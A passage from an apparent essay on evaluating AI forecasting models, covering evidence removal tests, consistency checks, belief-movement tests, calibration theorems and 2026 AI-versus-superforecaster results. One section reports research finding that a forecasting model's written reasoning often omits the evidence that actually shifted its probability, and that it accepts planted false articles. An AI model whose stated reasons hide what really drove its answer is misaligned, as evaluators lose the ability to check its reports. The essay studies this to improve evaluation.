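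*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) examines the related problem of models that lack recent news. One question was whether South Korea's central bank would leave its interest rate unchanged in July 2026. Models without search saw a long series of unchanged rates and gave 60% to 83%. With search, they read about a split vote, the governor's comments and rising inflation, and all of them gave 30% or less. The bank raised the rate. The model that started at 83% had to treat the news as evidence against an unchanged rate with a likelihood ratio of at least 11.

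Across about 300 questions, search turned 41 bad average forecasts into good ones and 11 good ones into bad ones, where "bad" means a worse score than always answering 50%. These counts cover all kinds of error, not just outdated patterns. One of the harmful cases involved a false reason to depart from the base rate. The question was whether India would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by mid-September, which it didn't. With one set of sources, every model gave 40% or less. With another, four models rose to between 50% and 75% because they relied on unofficial reports over newer official statements.

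### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An evaluator can check a likelihood ratio only for a reason the model gives, and that may not be the reason behind the forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast. The model reads a question and a few news articles, reasons in writing, then gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right.

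The researchers removed one article at a time from the material for 354 questions. They ran each version three times and compared the average probability and the reasoning text with those from the full set of articles. In 460 of 1,303 removals, the probability changed by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it normally does between runs, so someone reading it would not have known that the article mattered.

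Some of those 107 changes may be noise, because 5 points is a small difference between two averages of three runs. Single runs of the Bridgewater system typically differed from their average by about 7 points. If this model's runs vary as much, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 5 points about 38% of the time. The removals produced one that large 35% of the time. The measure of textual change is also crude, since it compares words and characters, not arguments.

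In a second test, Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article, written by another language model, to each of 489 questions. The model accepted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81% of the questions. It mentioned the article but resisted it on 15%, and followed the article without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

The researchers also trained probes, small programs that read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to estimate whether its answer would turn out to be correct. When the researchers added or removed an article, a probe's estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning text hadn't changed, they did so 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

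Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, but that seems too strong. The probe tracks the model's confidence, but an evaluator can't use it to identify which article changed that confidence. If the probe reads the same runs that produce the stated probabilities, the same random variation could affect both its readings and those probabilities. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial systems rarely have.

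A larger model from the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, usually had an answer before it began to reason. When the researchers made it answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions, with nearly the same confidence. Its accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points higher when it reasoned before answering. The immediate answers could still rest on good evidence, because the model had already read the articles. But much of the written reasoning may justify a forecast that the model would have made without it. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

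### Removing the evidence and running the model again

Since the stated reason may not be the real one, an evaluator should test it by taking the evidence away:

1. Ask the model which fact contributed most to the departure and where it found that fact.
2. Check that the fact is true, that it was available when the forecast was due, and that the base rate doesn't already reflect it.
3. Delete the fact from everything the model reads, including other articles that repeat it, and block pages that would let the model find it again.
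4. Run the model several times with the fact and several times without it, in separate sessions, and compare the averages.
5. Delete an unrelated passage of similar length instead, to check that the forecast doesn't move just because the text is shorter.

If single runs typically vary by 7 points, ten runs with the fact and ten without it will measure the difference with a standard error of about 3 points. Suppose the model says it gave our bill 70% because of the pledges, and the average falls to 30% without them. The pledges then account for 40 of the 50 points. The other 10 come from something else, perhaps another fact or a general tendency towards high forecasts, and the evaluator can ask the model about those next.

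If the average forecast stays near 70% without the pledges, they may not have been the reason for it. But the model might have a second fact that is enough by itself, such as the party leader's sponsorship. Deleting both facts together can show this. Deletion doesn't work if the model remembers the fact from training, so the test is most useful for recent news.

If a forecast falls back towards the base rate when a piece of evidence is removed, this shows that the model used the evidence, but not that it gave the evidence the right weight. For example, a model that believes a false article will move back when the article is removed, and so pass the test. Checking the facts would catch that mistake, but a model can also give too much weight to a true fact.

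To judge whether the model gave the newspaper report the right weight, the evaluator can calculate the likelihood ratio that the model implicitly used. Moving from 30% to 70% implies a ratio of 5.4. If the report's true ratio is 6.7, as in the earlier example, the model gave it slightly too little weight. The right forecast from a 20% base rate is 62.5%, so the 70% is too high only because the model started from 30%. If such reports are only twice as common for bills that pass as for bills that fail, the right forecast is 33%, yet the removal test would give the same result. The evaluator can find the true ratio only by counting how often similar reports appeared before bills passed and before bills failed. If nobody has kept those records, the best substitute is the share of the model's earlier departures that turned out to be justified.

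## Checks that do not wait for outcomes

A record of earlier departures takes time to collect, and for some questions it will never exist. If a model gives a 70% chance that a law will still be in force in 2060, nobody can score that forecast for decades. An evaluator can look for errors today by giving the model problems with known answers, comparing its forecasts with one another, watching how they change, and comparing them with other forecasters' answers.

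### Problems with a known answer

In an invented case, the evaluator can state exactly how strong the evidence is. Suppose we give a model the 20% base rate and the last section's figures on how common majority pledges are, and say that this bill has them. The right answer is 83%. If we repeat the question with different base rates and different strengths of evidence, we can fit this equation to the answers:

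Log odds of the answer = a × (log odds of the base rate) + c × (log of the likelihood ratio)

Both a and c should be 1. A value of a below 1 is base-rate neglect, and a value of c above 1 is overreaction. Given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9.3, a model with an a of 0.5 and a c of 1 would answer 82% for a base rate of 20%, where the right answer is 70%, and 68% for a base rate of 5%, where the right answer is 33%. You can't distinguish the two errors from a single question, since an overreacting model could also have answered 82% for the 20% base rate.

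In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain used two-player poker, where a program can calculate the exact probabilities. They compared 1,084 stated beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, with two sets of exact probabilities, one based only on the cards and the other also on the opponent's actions. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the exact figure was 66%. Its beliefs moved three to six times as far as they should have, and the size of the movement was almost uncorrelated with the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06).

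People have a milder form of this problem. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) finds that they react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. An evaluator should therefore test forecasters with evidence of several strengths, because a forecaster who always adjusts by the same amount will look right at the strength that warrants that adjustment.

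Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested forecasts of random series in which each value is a fixed share of the previous one plus chance variation. If this share, called persistence, is 0.4, the forecast after a value of 50 should be 20. The researchers simulated 600 series per experiment, with persistence from 0 to 1. They showed each model a chart of the first 40 values, asked for forecasts, revealed one more value and asked again, for five rounds. When forecasting one step ahead, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved as if persistence was close to its true value. Like people, three smaller models, including GPT-4o, overstated persistence, especially when it was low.

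The large models also overstated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead, and when the researchers told them what kind of process produced the series. I don't think either result shows much irrationality. The researchers take a fifth root to calculate persistence from five-step forecasts, which magnifies small errors. If the true persistence is 0 and a forecast moves by 1% of the latest value, the calculated persistence is 0.40. In the other experiment, the researchers told the models that persistence was between 0 and 1. An ideal forecaster who knew only that and had seen 40 values would also act as if persistence were about 0.13 when it was really 0.

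Stock returns are a harder case because nobody knows the right forecast. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) ran 1,283 contests in which they gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them for the following week. The model gave higher ranks to stocks that had recently risen, although such stocks tended to do worse afterwards. To test whether this tendency was general, the researchers simulated returns with known patterns. GPT-4o still predicted that recent movements would continue, even when rises tended to follow falls. The best of several revised prompts reduced this tendency by about 30%.

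The same study asked the model for ranges that should contain the actual monthly return 80% of the time. The model's ranges contained it about 69% of the time. A range taken directly from the historical data the model had seen contained it 78% of the time, so the model had enough information to do better.

These results transfer only partly to real forecasting. A model that misuses a base rate when the prompt states every number will probably misuse one in real forecasts too. Success is weaker evidence about real forecasts, because textbooks contain many such problems and the prompt supplies the likelihood ratio, which is the hardest thing to judge in real life. Format also matters, since GPT-4o was more optimistic when given charts of returns than charts of prices. All the models in these three studies are old, so an evaluator should write new problems for the current model, in the same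 format as the real questions. As a compromise, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) adds one sentence that should clearly move the forecast in one direction, but not by an exact amount. It warns that a model already at 100% has no room to move up, so the starting forecast should not be extreme.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

If a model gives our bill a 30% chance of passing by June and a 25% chance of passing by December, at least one forecast is wrong, because any bill that passes by June has also passed by December. Probabilities that obey the rules of logic are called coherent, and we can check whether they are coherent without knowing the outcomes.

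In *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed judging models this way when nobody can check their answers directly. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke even simple rules, such as that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules and measured violations by the profit a trader could make from them. The trader bets against the model's probabilities, and the violation is the largest profit that is certain whatever happens. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, it is:

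Violation = −2 log [√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

If a model gives our bill a 70% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing, the violation score is 0.043, and the trader's own probability of passing is 60%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% miss the required total by 10 points, as do forecasts of 89% and 1%, but the first pair scores 0.01 and the second 0.057. The researchers counted scores of 0.01 or more as failures. Our deadline error scores about 0.003, so it would pass.

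They tested eight models on groups of related questions, some from Metaculus and Manifold and others from news articles. For five of the checks, the table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed and how strongly violations correlated with worse Brier scores across the models and prompts tested. The first figure in each cell is for the forecasting sites and the second is for the news questions.

| Check | Rule | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with Brier score |
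|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same forecast | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence, including deadlines | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conjunction | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and no less likely than their sum minus 100% | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
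| Conditional | A, times B given A, equals "A and B" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

A range of forecasts satisfies the consequence and conjunction rules, while the other three rules require an exact match. The lower failure rates for consequence and conjunction therefore don't mean that models understand those rules better.

Some failures will be due to noise. If single runs typically differ from a model's average by 7 points, the sum of two runs will miss 100% by more than 10 points about 31% of the time, even if the model's average forecasts sum to exactly 100%. Averaging several runs of each question before applying the check prevents most of these failures.

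The conditional check predicted accuracy best. Errors on a general knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. But the researchers compared few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that coherence makes forecasts accurate. Another of their experiments suggests it doesn't. They corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and replacing its answers with the trader's coherent ones. The corrected forecasts were more coherent on the rules used for the correction, but they weren't reliably more coherent on other rules or reliably more accurate.

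These models date from 2024, but Cho and Koshiyama found that newer ones still break the negation rule when asked separately for the chances of success and failure. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks based on questions that resolve by 2028, and an evaluator can apply these checks to any model now.

Two other checks are especially useful when forecasts depart from a base rate. First, we can ask the model how many of 100 bills will pass, and separately ask for each bill's chance of passing. The 100 chances should add up to the expected number of passes. If the model's estimate is 20 but the chances add up to 35, the individual forecasts are too high on average relative to that estimate. Second, we can compare forecasts for events that exclude each other. If only one of two rival bills can pass and the model gives each a 70% chance, at least one forecast is too high by 20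 points or more.

Logic sets only loose limits on forecasts for different deadlines, so the evaluator should also consider how the chance builds up over time. A model that gives a bill a 30% chance of passing by June and a 31% chance by December is coherent, but its forecasts imply that the bill has almost no chance in the second half of the year. If a bill that hadn't passed by June still had a 30% chance in the second half, the December forecast would be 51%. The lower forecast might be justified if, for example, the session ends in June. Without such a reason, the model's forecasts probably don't take the deadline into account.

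### How far a forecast should move

Forecasts for the same event on different dates provide another test. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, showed that someone who updates by Bayes's rule must, on average, become more certain by exactly as much as their forecasts move. For a forecast p, they define uncertainty as p(1 − p). Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Then, over any period:

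Expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

To prove this, note first that if a forecast goes from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). A Bayesian's expected next forecast equals the current one, since anyone who expects to be at 80% tomorrow should say 80% today. The average of p − p′ is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression.

A forecast that starts at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16, which falls to zero once the outcome is known. Its total movement should therefore average 0.16, however the news arrives. If the news arrives all at once, the forecast rises to 100% one time in five, with a movement of 0.64, and falls to 0% the other four times, with a movement of 0.04, for an average of 0.16.

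The test can be run before the outcomes are known. Suppose 100 forecasts on independent questions start at 20%, and a month later half are at 30% and half at 10%. The movement, measured as the average squared change, is 0.01, and average uncertainty, p(1 − p), has fallen by the same amount, from 0.16 to 0.15, as it should. If instead half are at 40% and half are still at 20%, the movement is 0.02 but uncertainty has risen to 0.20, which is a warning sign across this many questions.

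Overreaction produces too much movement. If a report about our bill is favorable for 80% of bills that pass and 20% of bills that fail, the forecast should go from 20% to 50% after a favorable report and to 6% after an unfavorable one. A model that treats the report as two independent reports goes to 80% or 1.5% instead. Its average movement is then 0.138, which is 40% more than the 0.099 average fall in its uncertainty. Base-rate neglect also causes too much movement after a single piece of evidence, while underreaction and clinging to the old forecast cause too little.

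One question is rarely enough for this test. Under Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a Bayesian who starts at 20% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.18, and reaching that level would take several swings of more than 50 points. They suggest using enough questions for the total movement to reach at least 3, or about 19 resolved questions that started at 20%. In forecasts from more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 world events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on a sports betting market passed the test after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

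Noise is a serious problem for language models. If each reported forecast contains a random error with variance σ², every update adds 2σ² to the excess movement. With typical errors of 7 points, twenty weekly updates on our bill would add about 0.2, which is more than the total movement the forecasts should have. Asking the question ten times on each date and averaging the answers cuts this to about 0.02.

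The test also misses some errors. When p is 50%, 2p − 1 is zero, so no update from 50% can count as excessive. The search system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* starts at 50%, so the test could not flag its first and often largest update. A forecaster who ignores a piece of evidence also passes.

### What the movement tests show about language models

Studies disagree about which way language models err. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction of the next change, which it shouldn't. They had a second model estimate the first model's belief from each step of its written reasoning. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question, high beliefs tended to rise and low ones to fall as the reasoning went on. On forecasting questions, combinations that showed this pattern more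 strongly also had worse Brier scores.

The second model judged the text, though, and many texts begin cautiously and end with a firm conclusion. The pattern may partly reflect this habit rather than a real change in the forecast. The models also received no new evidence while they reasoned.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite when new data did arrive. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeatedly chose laboratory experiments and saw the results. All five overreacted, and their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. When the researchers simulated a perfectly rational agent and added random errors to the measurements of its beliefs, the standard tests wrongly showed overreaction. To correct the test of direction, they compared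 each change with the belief one step earlier, which has a separate measurement error.

Noise makes beliefs seem to swing back, so it can't explain why He and colleagues found the reverse. Both results could be right if reasoning strengthens a model's existing view but the model overreacts to new data. The overreaction result may not apply to forecasting events, because it comes from choosing experiments, which is quite a different task.

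Two examples from *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) show excess movement in search agents' forecasts. Asked whether a price would reach $188 in a certain week, one agent found a high of $189.33 and gave 98%. It then learned that only prices after the market's creation counted, and its forecast fell to 58%, 47% and then 45%. A calibrated forecaster at 98% should fall to 45% or lower at most 3.6% of the time. Another agent gave a 4% chance that someone would say "Leprechaun" in a television episode because the word is uncommon, then went to 94%, and the answer was yes. A calibrated forecaster at 4% should rise to 94% or higher at most 4.3% of the time. Two selected examples don't show how often these agents make such moves, but the first suggests that reading the rules before forecasting is a simple fix.

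*Are language models rational?* (2024) objects that Bayesian updating doesn't apply to many language models, because they have no perception and it is unclear what counts as evidence for them. I think an agent that reads the news has evidence in the relevant sense. Whether or not a model is irrational, an evaluator who can predict which way its forecast will move can improve the forecast now.

### Agreement between forecasters

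Without outcomes, one forecaster's answers can stand in for the truth when we score another's. This is the idea behind peer prediction, which rewards answers that help to predict what someone else will say about the same question. Plain agreement won't do, because two models that answer 20% every time agree perfectly. We can instead measure whether their forecasts rise and fall together from one question to the next. If each model's departures from the base rate combine shared information, shared mistakes and things specific to that model, and these are unrelated to one another, then:

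Covariance of the two models' forecasts = variance from shared information + variance from shared mistakes

The calculation removes each model's own errors, which makes it a useful test for them. But it also removes private knowledge that only one model has, so that model gets no credit for it. And it can't separate shared information from shared mistakes.

Reciprocal scoring asks forecasters to predict what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say, and scores them against that group's median forecast. When everyone has the same evidence, this encourages careful work, because a forecaster's own careful answer is usually the best guess at a careful group's answer. But it penalizes departures based on private knowledge, which an evaluator would want to hear about. Suppose only our model has information about the pledges, and it correctly predicts that the other group will say 25%. Answering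 25% gives it a perfect score, while answering with its actual forecast of 70% gives it a penalty of 0.20 on the Brier scale.

Language models are likely to share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. Chen and colleagues asked models from three companies to forecast the US stock market. GPT-4o's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. All three models relied on recent returns in a similar way, so a scoring system based on agreement would have rewarded that reliance whether or not recent returns predicted the market.

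Comparing models with people avoids some of these shared mistakes. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) measures a model's updates against changes in a human crowd's forecasts. It argues that the direction of these changes is reliable even when the crowd's probabilities are somewhat off. That seems reasonable, but the size of the changes seems less reliable, because the whole crowd may share the overreaction that Augenblick and Rabin found in individual forecasters.

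Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If two models read the same evidence about our bill and one gives 70% while the other gives 30%, at least one is 20 points or more from the right forecast for that evidence. The evaluator can then remove pieces of evidence to find out what the models disagree about.

### What a forecaster who knows nothing can pass

Passing these checks is weak evidence of knowledge, because someone who knows only the base rate passes most of them. Answering every question with the same probability satisfies six of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues used, or seven if that probability is 50%. A forecaster who looks up the right historical rate for each question satisfies all ten, because rates from a single set of past cases can't contradict each other. For example, if 20% of past bills passed, then 80% failed, and at least as many had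 passed by December as by June.

This forecaster also passes the movement test. Its forecast stays at 20% until the outcome is known, so before then both the movement and the fall in uncertainty are zero. If 20% of the bills pass, the final movement averages exactly 0.16, which equals the final fall in uncertainty. Reciprocal scoring rewards this forecaster whenever the other group stays close to the base rate. It fails only when the task requires it to use evidence, as in the invented cases with a known answer, or when peer prediction requires its forecasts to vary with someone else's.

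A model that fails a check may still have useful information. The language model that improved on the statistical forecast for 400 bills gave forecasts that were far too extreme, and a model like that would probably fail several of these tests. If our model gives the bill 70% but its other answers imply 40%, the contradiction shows that it has made a mistake, but not which number is closer to the truth. A sensible evaluator would stop relying on the 70% until the model had resolved the contradiction. If the model then gave 70% again and passed every check, we would still need outcomes from similar forecasts to know whether the 50-point departure was justified.

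## Judging a forecaster that knows more than its judges

Several of the checks so far need someone who understands the subject to decide whether a newspaper report of pledges is strong evidence, or whether the base rate already reflects a fact the model cites. But suppose the model gives our bill a 70% chance because of a pattern in forty years of committee records. Experts on the legislature study the explanation, can't tell whether the pattern means anything, and put the chance at 25%.

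Experts' disagreement with a model is weak evidence against it, because a model that knows more than the experts should often disagree with them. For example, the calibrated model in the first section gives each bill either a 70% or a 7.5% chance, and all of these forecasts would look wrong to an expert who correctly gives every bill a 20% chance.

Agreement is also weak evidence in the model's favor. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked two AI forecasting systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their forecasts were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. All three forecasts may be right, but they may also share a mistake, and nobody can check until 2040.

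Outcomes can still show whether the model knows something its judges don't, because the judges can check whether an event happened without understanding the forecast. The most useful cases are past ones where the model and the experts disagreed. But this works only if the test can distinguish knowledge from clever guessing, which some well-known tests can't do.

### Calibrated without knowing anything

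In 1998, the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a proof that a forecaster with no knowledge can be sure of passing a calibration test. Getting it published took them seven years. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected it on the grounds that the result couldn't be true.

Anyone who knows that it rains on 20% of days can be calibrated by always forecasting a 20% chance of rain. Foster and Vohra's forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. This holds whether or not the weather follows a pattern, and even if an opponent who has seen all the earlier forecasts chooses the weather.

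The forecaster succeeds by randomizing. An opponent can defeat a predictable forecaster by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. This strategy fails if the opponent has to choose the weather before the forecaster draws a forecast at random. Suppose it has rained too often on days with a 40% forecast and too rarely on days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster picks one of these two forecasts at random. Rain would improve the record for 50% and worsen the record for 40%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right probability of choosing each forecast, the two effects nearly cancel, whatever the weather.

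Hart's proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory. If the forecaster knew the opponent's plan, including any randomization in it, stating the true probability each day would keep the forecaster calibrated. So every plan has a good reply, and the theorem implies that in a finite game a single randomized strategy must then do well against every plan. Hart also shows that the expected gap between forecasts and frequencies is at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and at most 5 after 8,000.

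Later work extended the result far beyond calibration. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that covers any test using only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. If a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass such a test, someone who knows nothing can also find a way to be likely to pass it, whatever happens. As before, this is because forecasting the true probabilities is likely to pass in every possible world, so there is a single random strategy that is likely to pass in all of them.

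An evaluator should therefore not treat calibration as evidence of knowledge, however long the record. But the random strategy doesn't guarantee any discrimination. If 20% is the right forecast for every bill, no strategy has a better expected Brier score than always forecasting 20%.

The theorems also make a demanding assumption, that the test must pass anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. A test that requires forecasters to beat the base rate doesn't meet this condition, because it fails a perfectly informed forecaster when there is nothing to know beyond the base rate. That is acceptable here, since we want to know whether the model has private knowledge, not whether it is honest.

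### Asking for more than forecasts

A tester can also catch a bluffing forecaster by asking for a complete theory before anything has happened, including what the forecaster would predict after every possible sequence of events. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of this kind that the true theory is certain to pass and that no random choice of theory can be sure of passing. It works because the tester can examine forecasts for events that never took place.

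No person could write down such a theory for world politics. An evaluator can come closer to one with a frozen AI model by giving copies of it different invented news and recording their forecasts, but could test only a tiny share of the possible histories.

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) study payment instead. They define an expert as someone who can find things out, which fits a language model that searches the web. In their example, one theory gives an event a 75% chance, a rival theory gives it 25%, and a pilot study points to the correct theory three times out of four.

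Suppose a buyer pays a forecaster $45 to name the less likely outcome, with a penalty of $100 if that outcome occurs. Someone who thinks the theories equally likely and can't run the study will pay the penalty half the time, so they expect to lose $5 and should decline. Someone who can run the study for $5 will pay the penalty 37.5% of the time, so they expect to gain $2.50 after the cost of the study.

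The contract deters a bluffer who is unsure, but one who is confident in either theory will still accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that all such contracts have this limit. If experts can't learn anything new after signing, no contract that every expert would accept can deter any bluffer.

### Comparing the model with a rival

The simplest solution is to add a second forecaster. Two forecasters who keep disagreeing can't both pass the cross-calibration test described earlier. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proved that an informed forecaster is certain to pass the test in the long run, whatever the others do. An uninformed forecaster competing with an informed one will fail in all but a small set of possible worlds, in a technical sense of "small".

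Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, use a simpler method. They multiply the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and choose the forecaster with the larger product. Feinberg and Stewart explain that an uninformed forecaster is unlikely to win unless their forecasts are close to the truth on all but a fixed number of occasions, which is the same for every strategy. When tested alone, an uninformed forecaster can avoid detection by randomizing their forecasts, but an informed rival's forecasts show the tester what the true probabilities were.

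If both forecasters are ignorant, though, one of them still wins the comparison. Two ignorant forecasters can almost never both pass a stricter form of cross-calibration, although it will sometimes fail a real expert. The proof assumes that the forecasters make their random choices independently, which may not be true of two language models trained on much of the same text.

### Betting against the base rate

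The rival doesn't have to be an expert. It can be the base rate, which gives a test that requires no understanding of the model. Start with a stake of 1 and update it after every question:

New stake = old stake × (model's probability of what happened) / (base rate's probability of what happened)

The stake is multiplied by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 if our bill passes and by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 if it fails. If the base rate is right, this is a fair bet, since 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 1.

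If the base rate is right for every question, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Every bet is then fair, so an evaluator who stops as soon as the stake reaches 20 still has an expected final stake of 1. If more than 5% of runs ended at 20 or above, those runs alone would push the average above 1. The 5% limit holds for any number of questions, so the evaluator can check the stake after each outcome and stop at any time. With an ordinary significance test, repeated checks would raise the rate of false alarms.

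In the section on scoring, the base rate was 20%, and Model A correctly gave 60% to a fifth of the questions and 10% to the rest. The natural logarithm of its stake grows by an average of 0.106 per question. Since the logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, the stake reaches 20 in about 28 questions at that rate.

Yet it took about 180 questions to show that A had a better Brier score than the base rate. The difference comes mainly from the claim being tested rather than from betting itself, since the regression test for added information would need about 37 questions. If 20% were right for every question, A's departures would all be errors, and its score would be 0.04 worse than the base rate's. Its score is in fact 0.04 better, which is 0.08 from the result expected under that claim but only 0.04 from equal scores. Doubling a difference cuts the number of questions needed to about a quarter.

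The claim is stronger, so it is easier to reject and rejecting it proves less. A large stake shows that the base rate was wrong for some questions and that the model departed from it in the right direction. It doesn't show that the model's probabilities are accurate, or that they would beat the base rate on the Brier score. The base rate might also just be out of date, so the test is worth repeating against a rate for each type of bill.

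A model can also have knowledge and still lose the bet. Model C's forecasts were informative but far too extreme, so its stake would shrink towards zero. The evaluator can fix this by betting only half of the current stake each time, which has the same effect as moving every forecast halfway to the base rate. C's stake would then reach 20 in about 51 questions. The evaluator has to choose the fraction before seeing any outcomes.

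Correlated questions can make the test too easy to pass by luck. The 5% limit holds only if each question's base rate is still right once the earlier outcomes are known. Suppose three bills depend on one party-line vote, so that all three pass or all three fail, and the chance of passing is 20%. A model with no private information that forecasts 60% for each bill will multiply its stake by 27 if they pass. It therefore has a 20% chance of passing the test, well above the 5% limit. To avoid this, the evaluator can average the multipliers of the three bills and count them as one bet, which limits the gain to a factor of 3. An evaluator who tests ten models also needs a higher threshold, because each model has its own chance of being lucky. Requiring each model's stake to reach 200 keeps the chance that any of them passes the test by luck below 5%.

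### AI and human forecasters in 2026

AI systems are no longer clearly behind the best human forecasters, but it is still unclear whether they know more. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On the automatically generated dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results.

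"Indistinguishable" means only that the data don't rule out equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. We would also see values like these if the systems were slightly worse or slightly better.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later. It acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026.

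Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasts came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated, although discussion and updating are central to superforecasting. It also says that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need only a sports database. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but these objections are reasonable.

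Its own evidence is weaker. In September 2025, its superforecasters gave a 100% chance that the US central bank would cut interest rates, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The bank did cut rates, and under the betting rule that success multiplies a stake by about 1.09. It would take around 36 such successes in a row to multiply the stake by 20, and one wrong forecast at 100% would reduce it to zero.

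Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by recruiting a team of ten professional forecasters each season. They have three days for each question and can discuss it. The bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using other questions, takes the median of each team's forecasts on yes/no questions, and scores the bots like this:

Head-to-head score = 100 × log (bots' probability of what happened / professionals' probability of what happened)

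The score is the logarithm of the ratio in the betting test, with the professionals in place of the base rate. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | Can chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | No |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | Yes |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | No |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | No |
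| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Yes |

In the spring, Metaculus compared the professional and bot teams on 99 questions, and the 95% interval for the score ran from −4.9 to 2.4. On the 63 yes/no questions, the average score was −2.5, so a stake on the professionals against the bots would have grown about fivefold, well short of twentyfold. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. Good Judgment's statement that the professionals had led every season "by a large margin" stopped being true in the spring.

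These figures are for the best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.1 in the summer. Individually, four of the ten professionals still did better than every bot in the summer, though nine had done so in the spring.

The Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete directly, has had more attention. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring. AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, which ended in September, according to the news agency AFP, and no AI had won before. But a Cup has only about fifty questions and many entrants, so the winner needs luck as well as skill. Midway through the summer, only two of the spring's top ten humans were in the top ten again, and a second Preseen bot that had also done well in spring was fortieth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares Cups to exhibition matches, even though de Neufville works with Preseen.

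A forecaster's rank also depends on who it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Metaculus bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in the spring Cup. That put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people, but in the lower half of the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions.

### How far a record carries over

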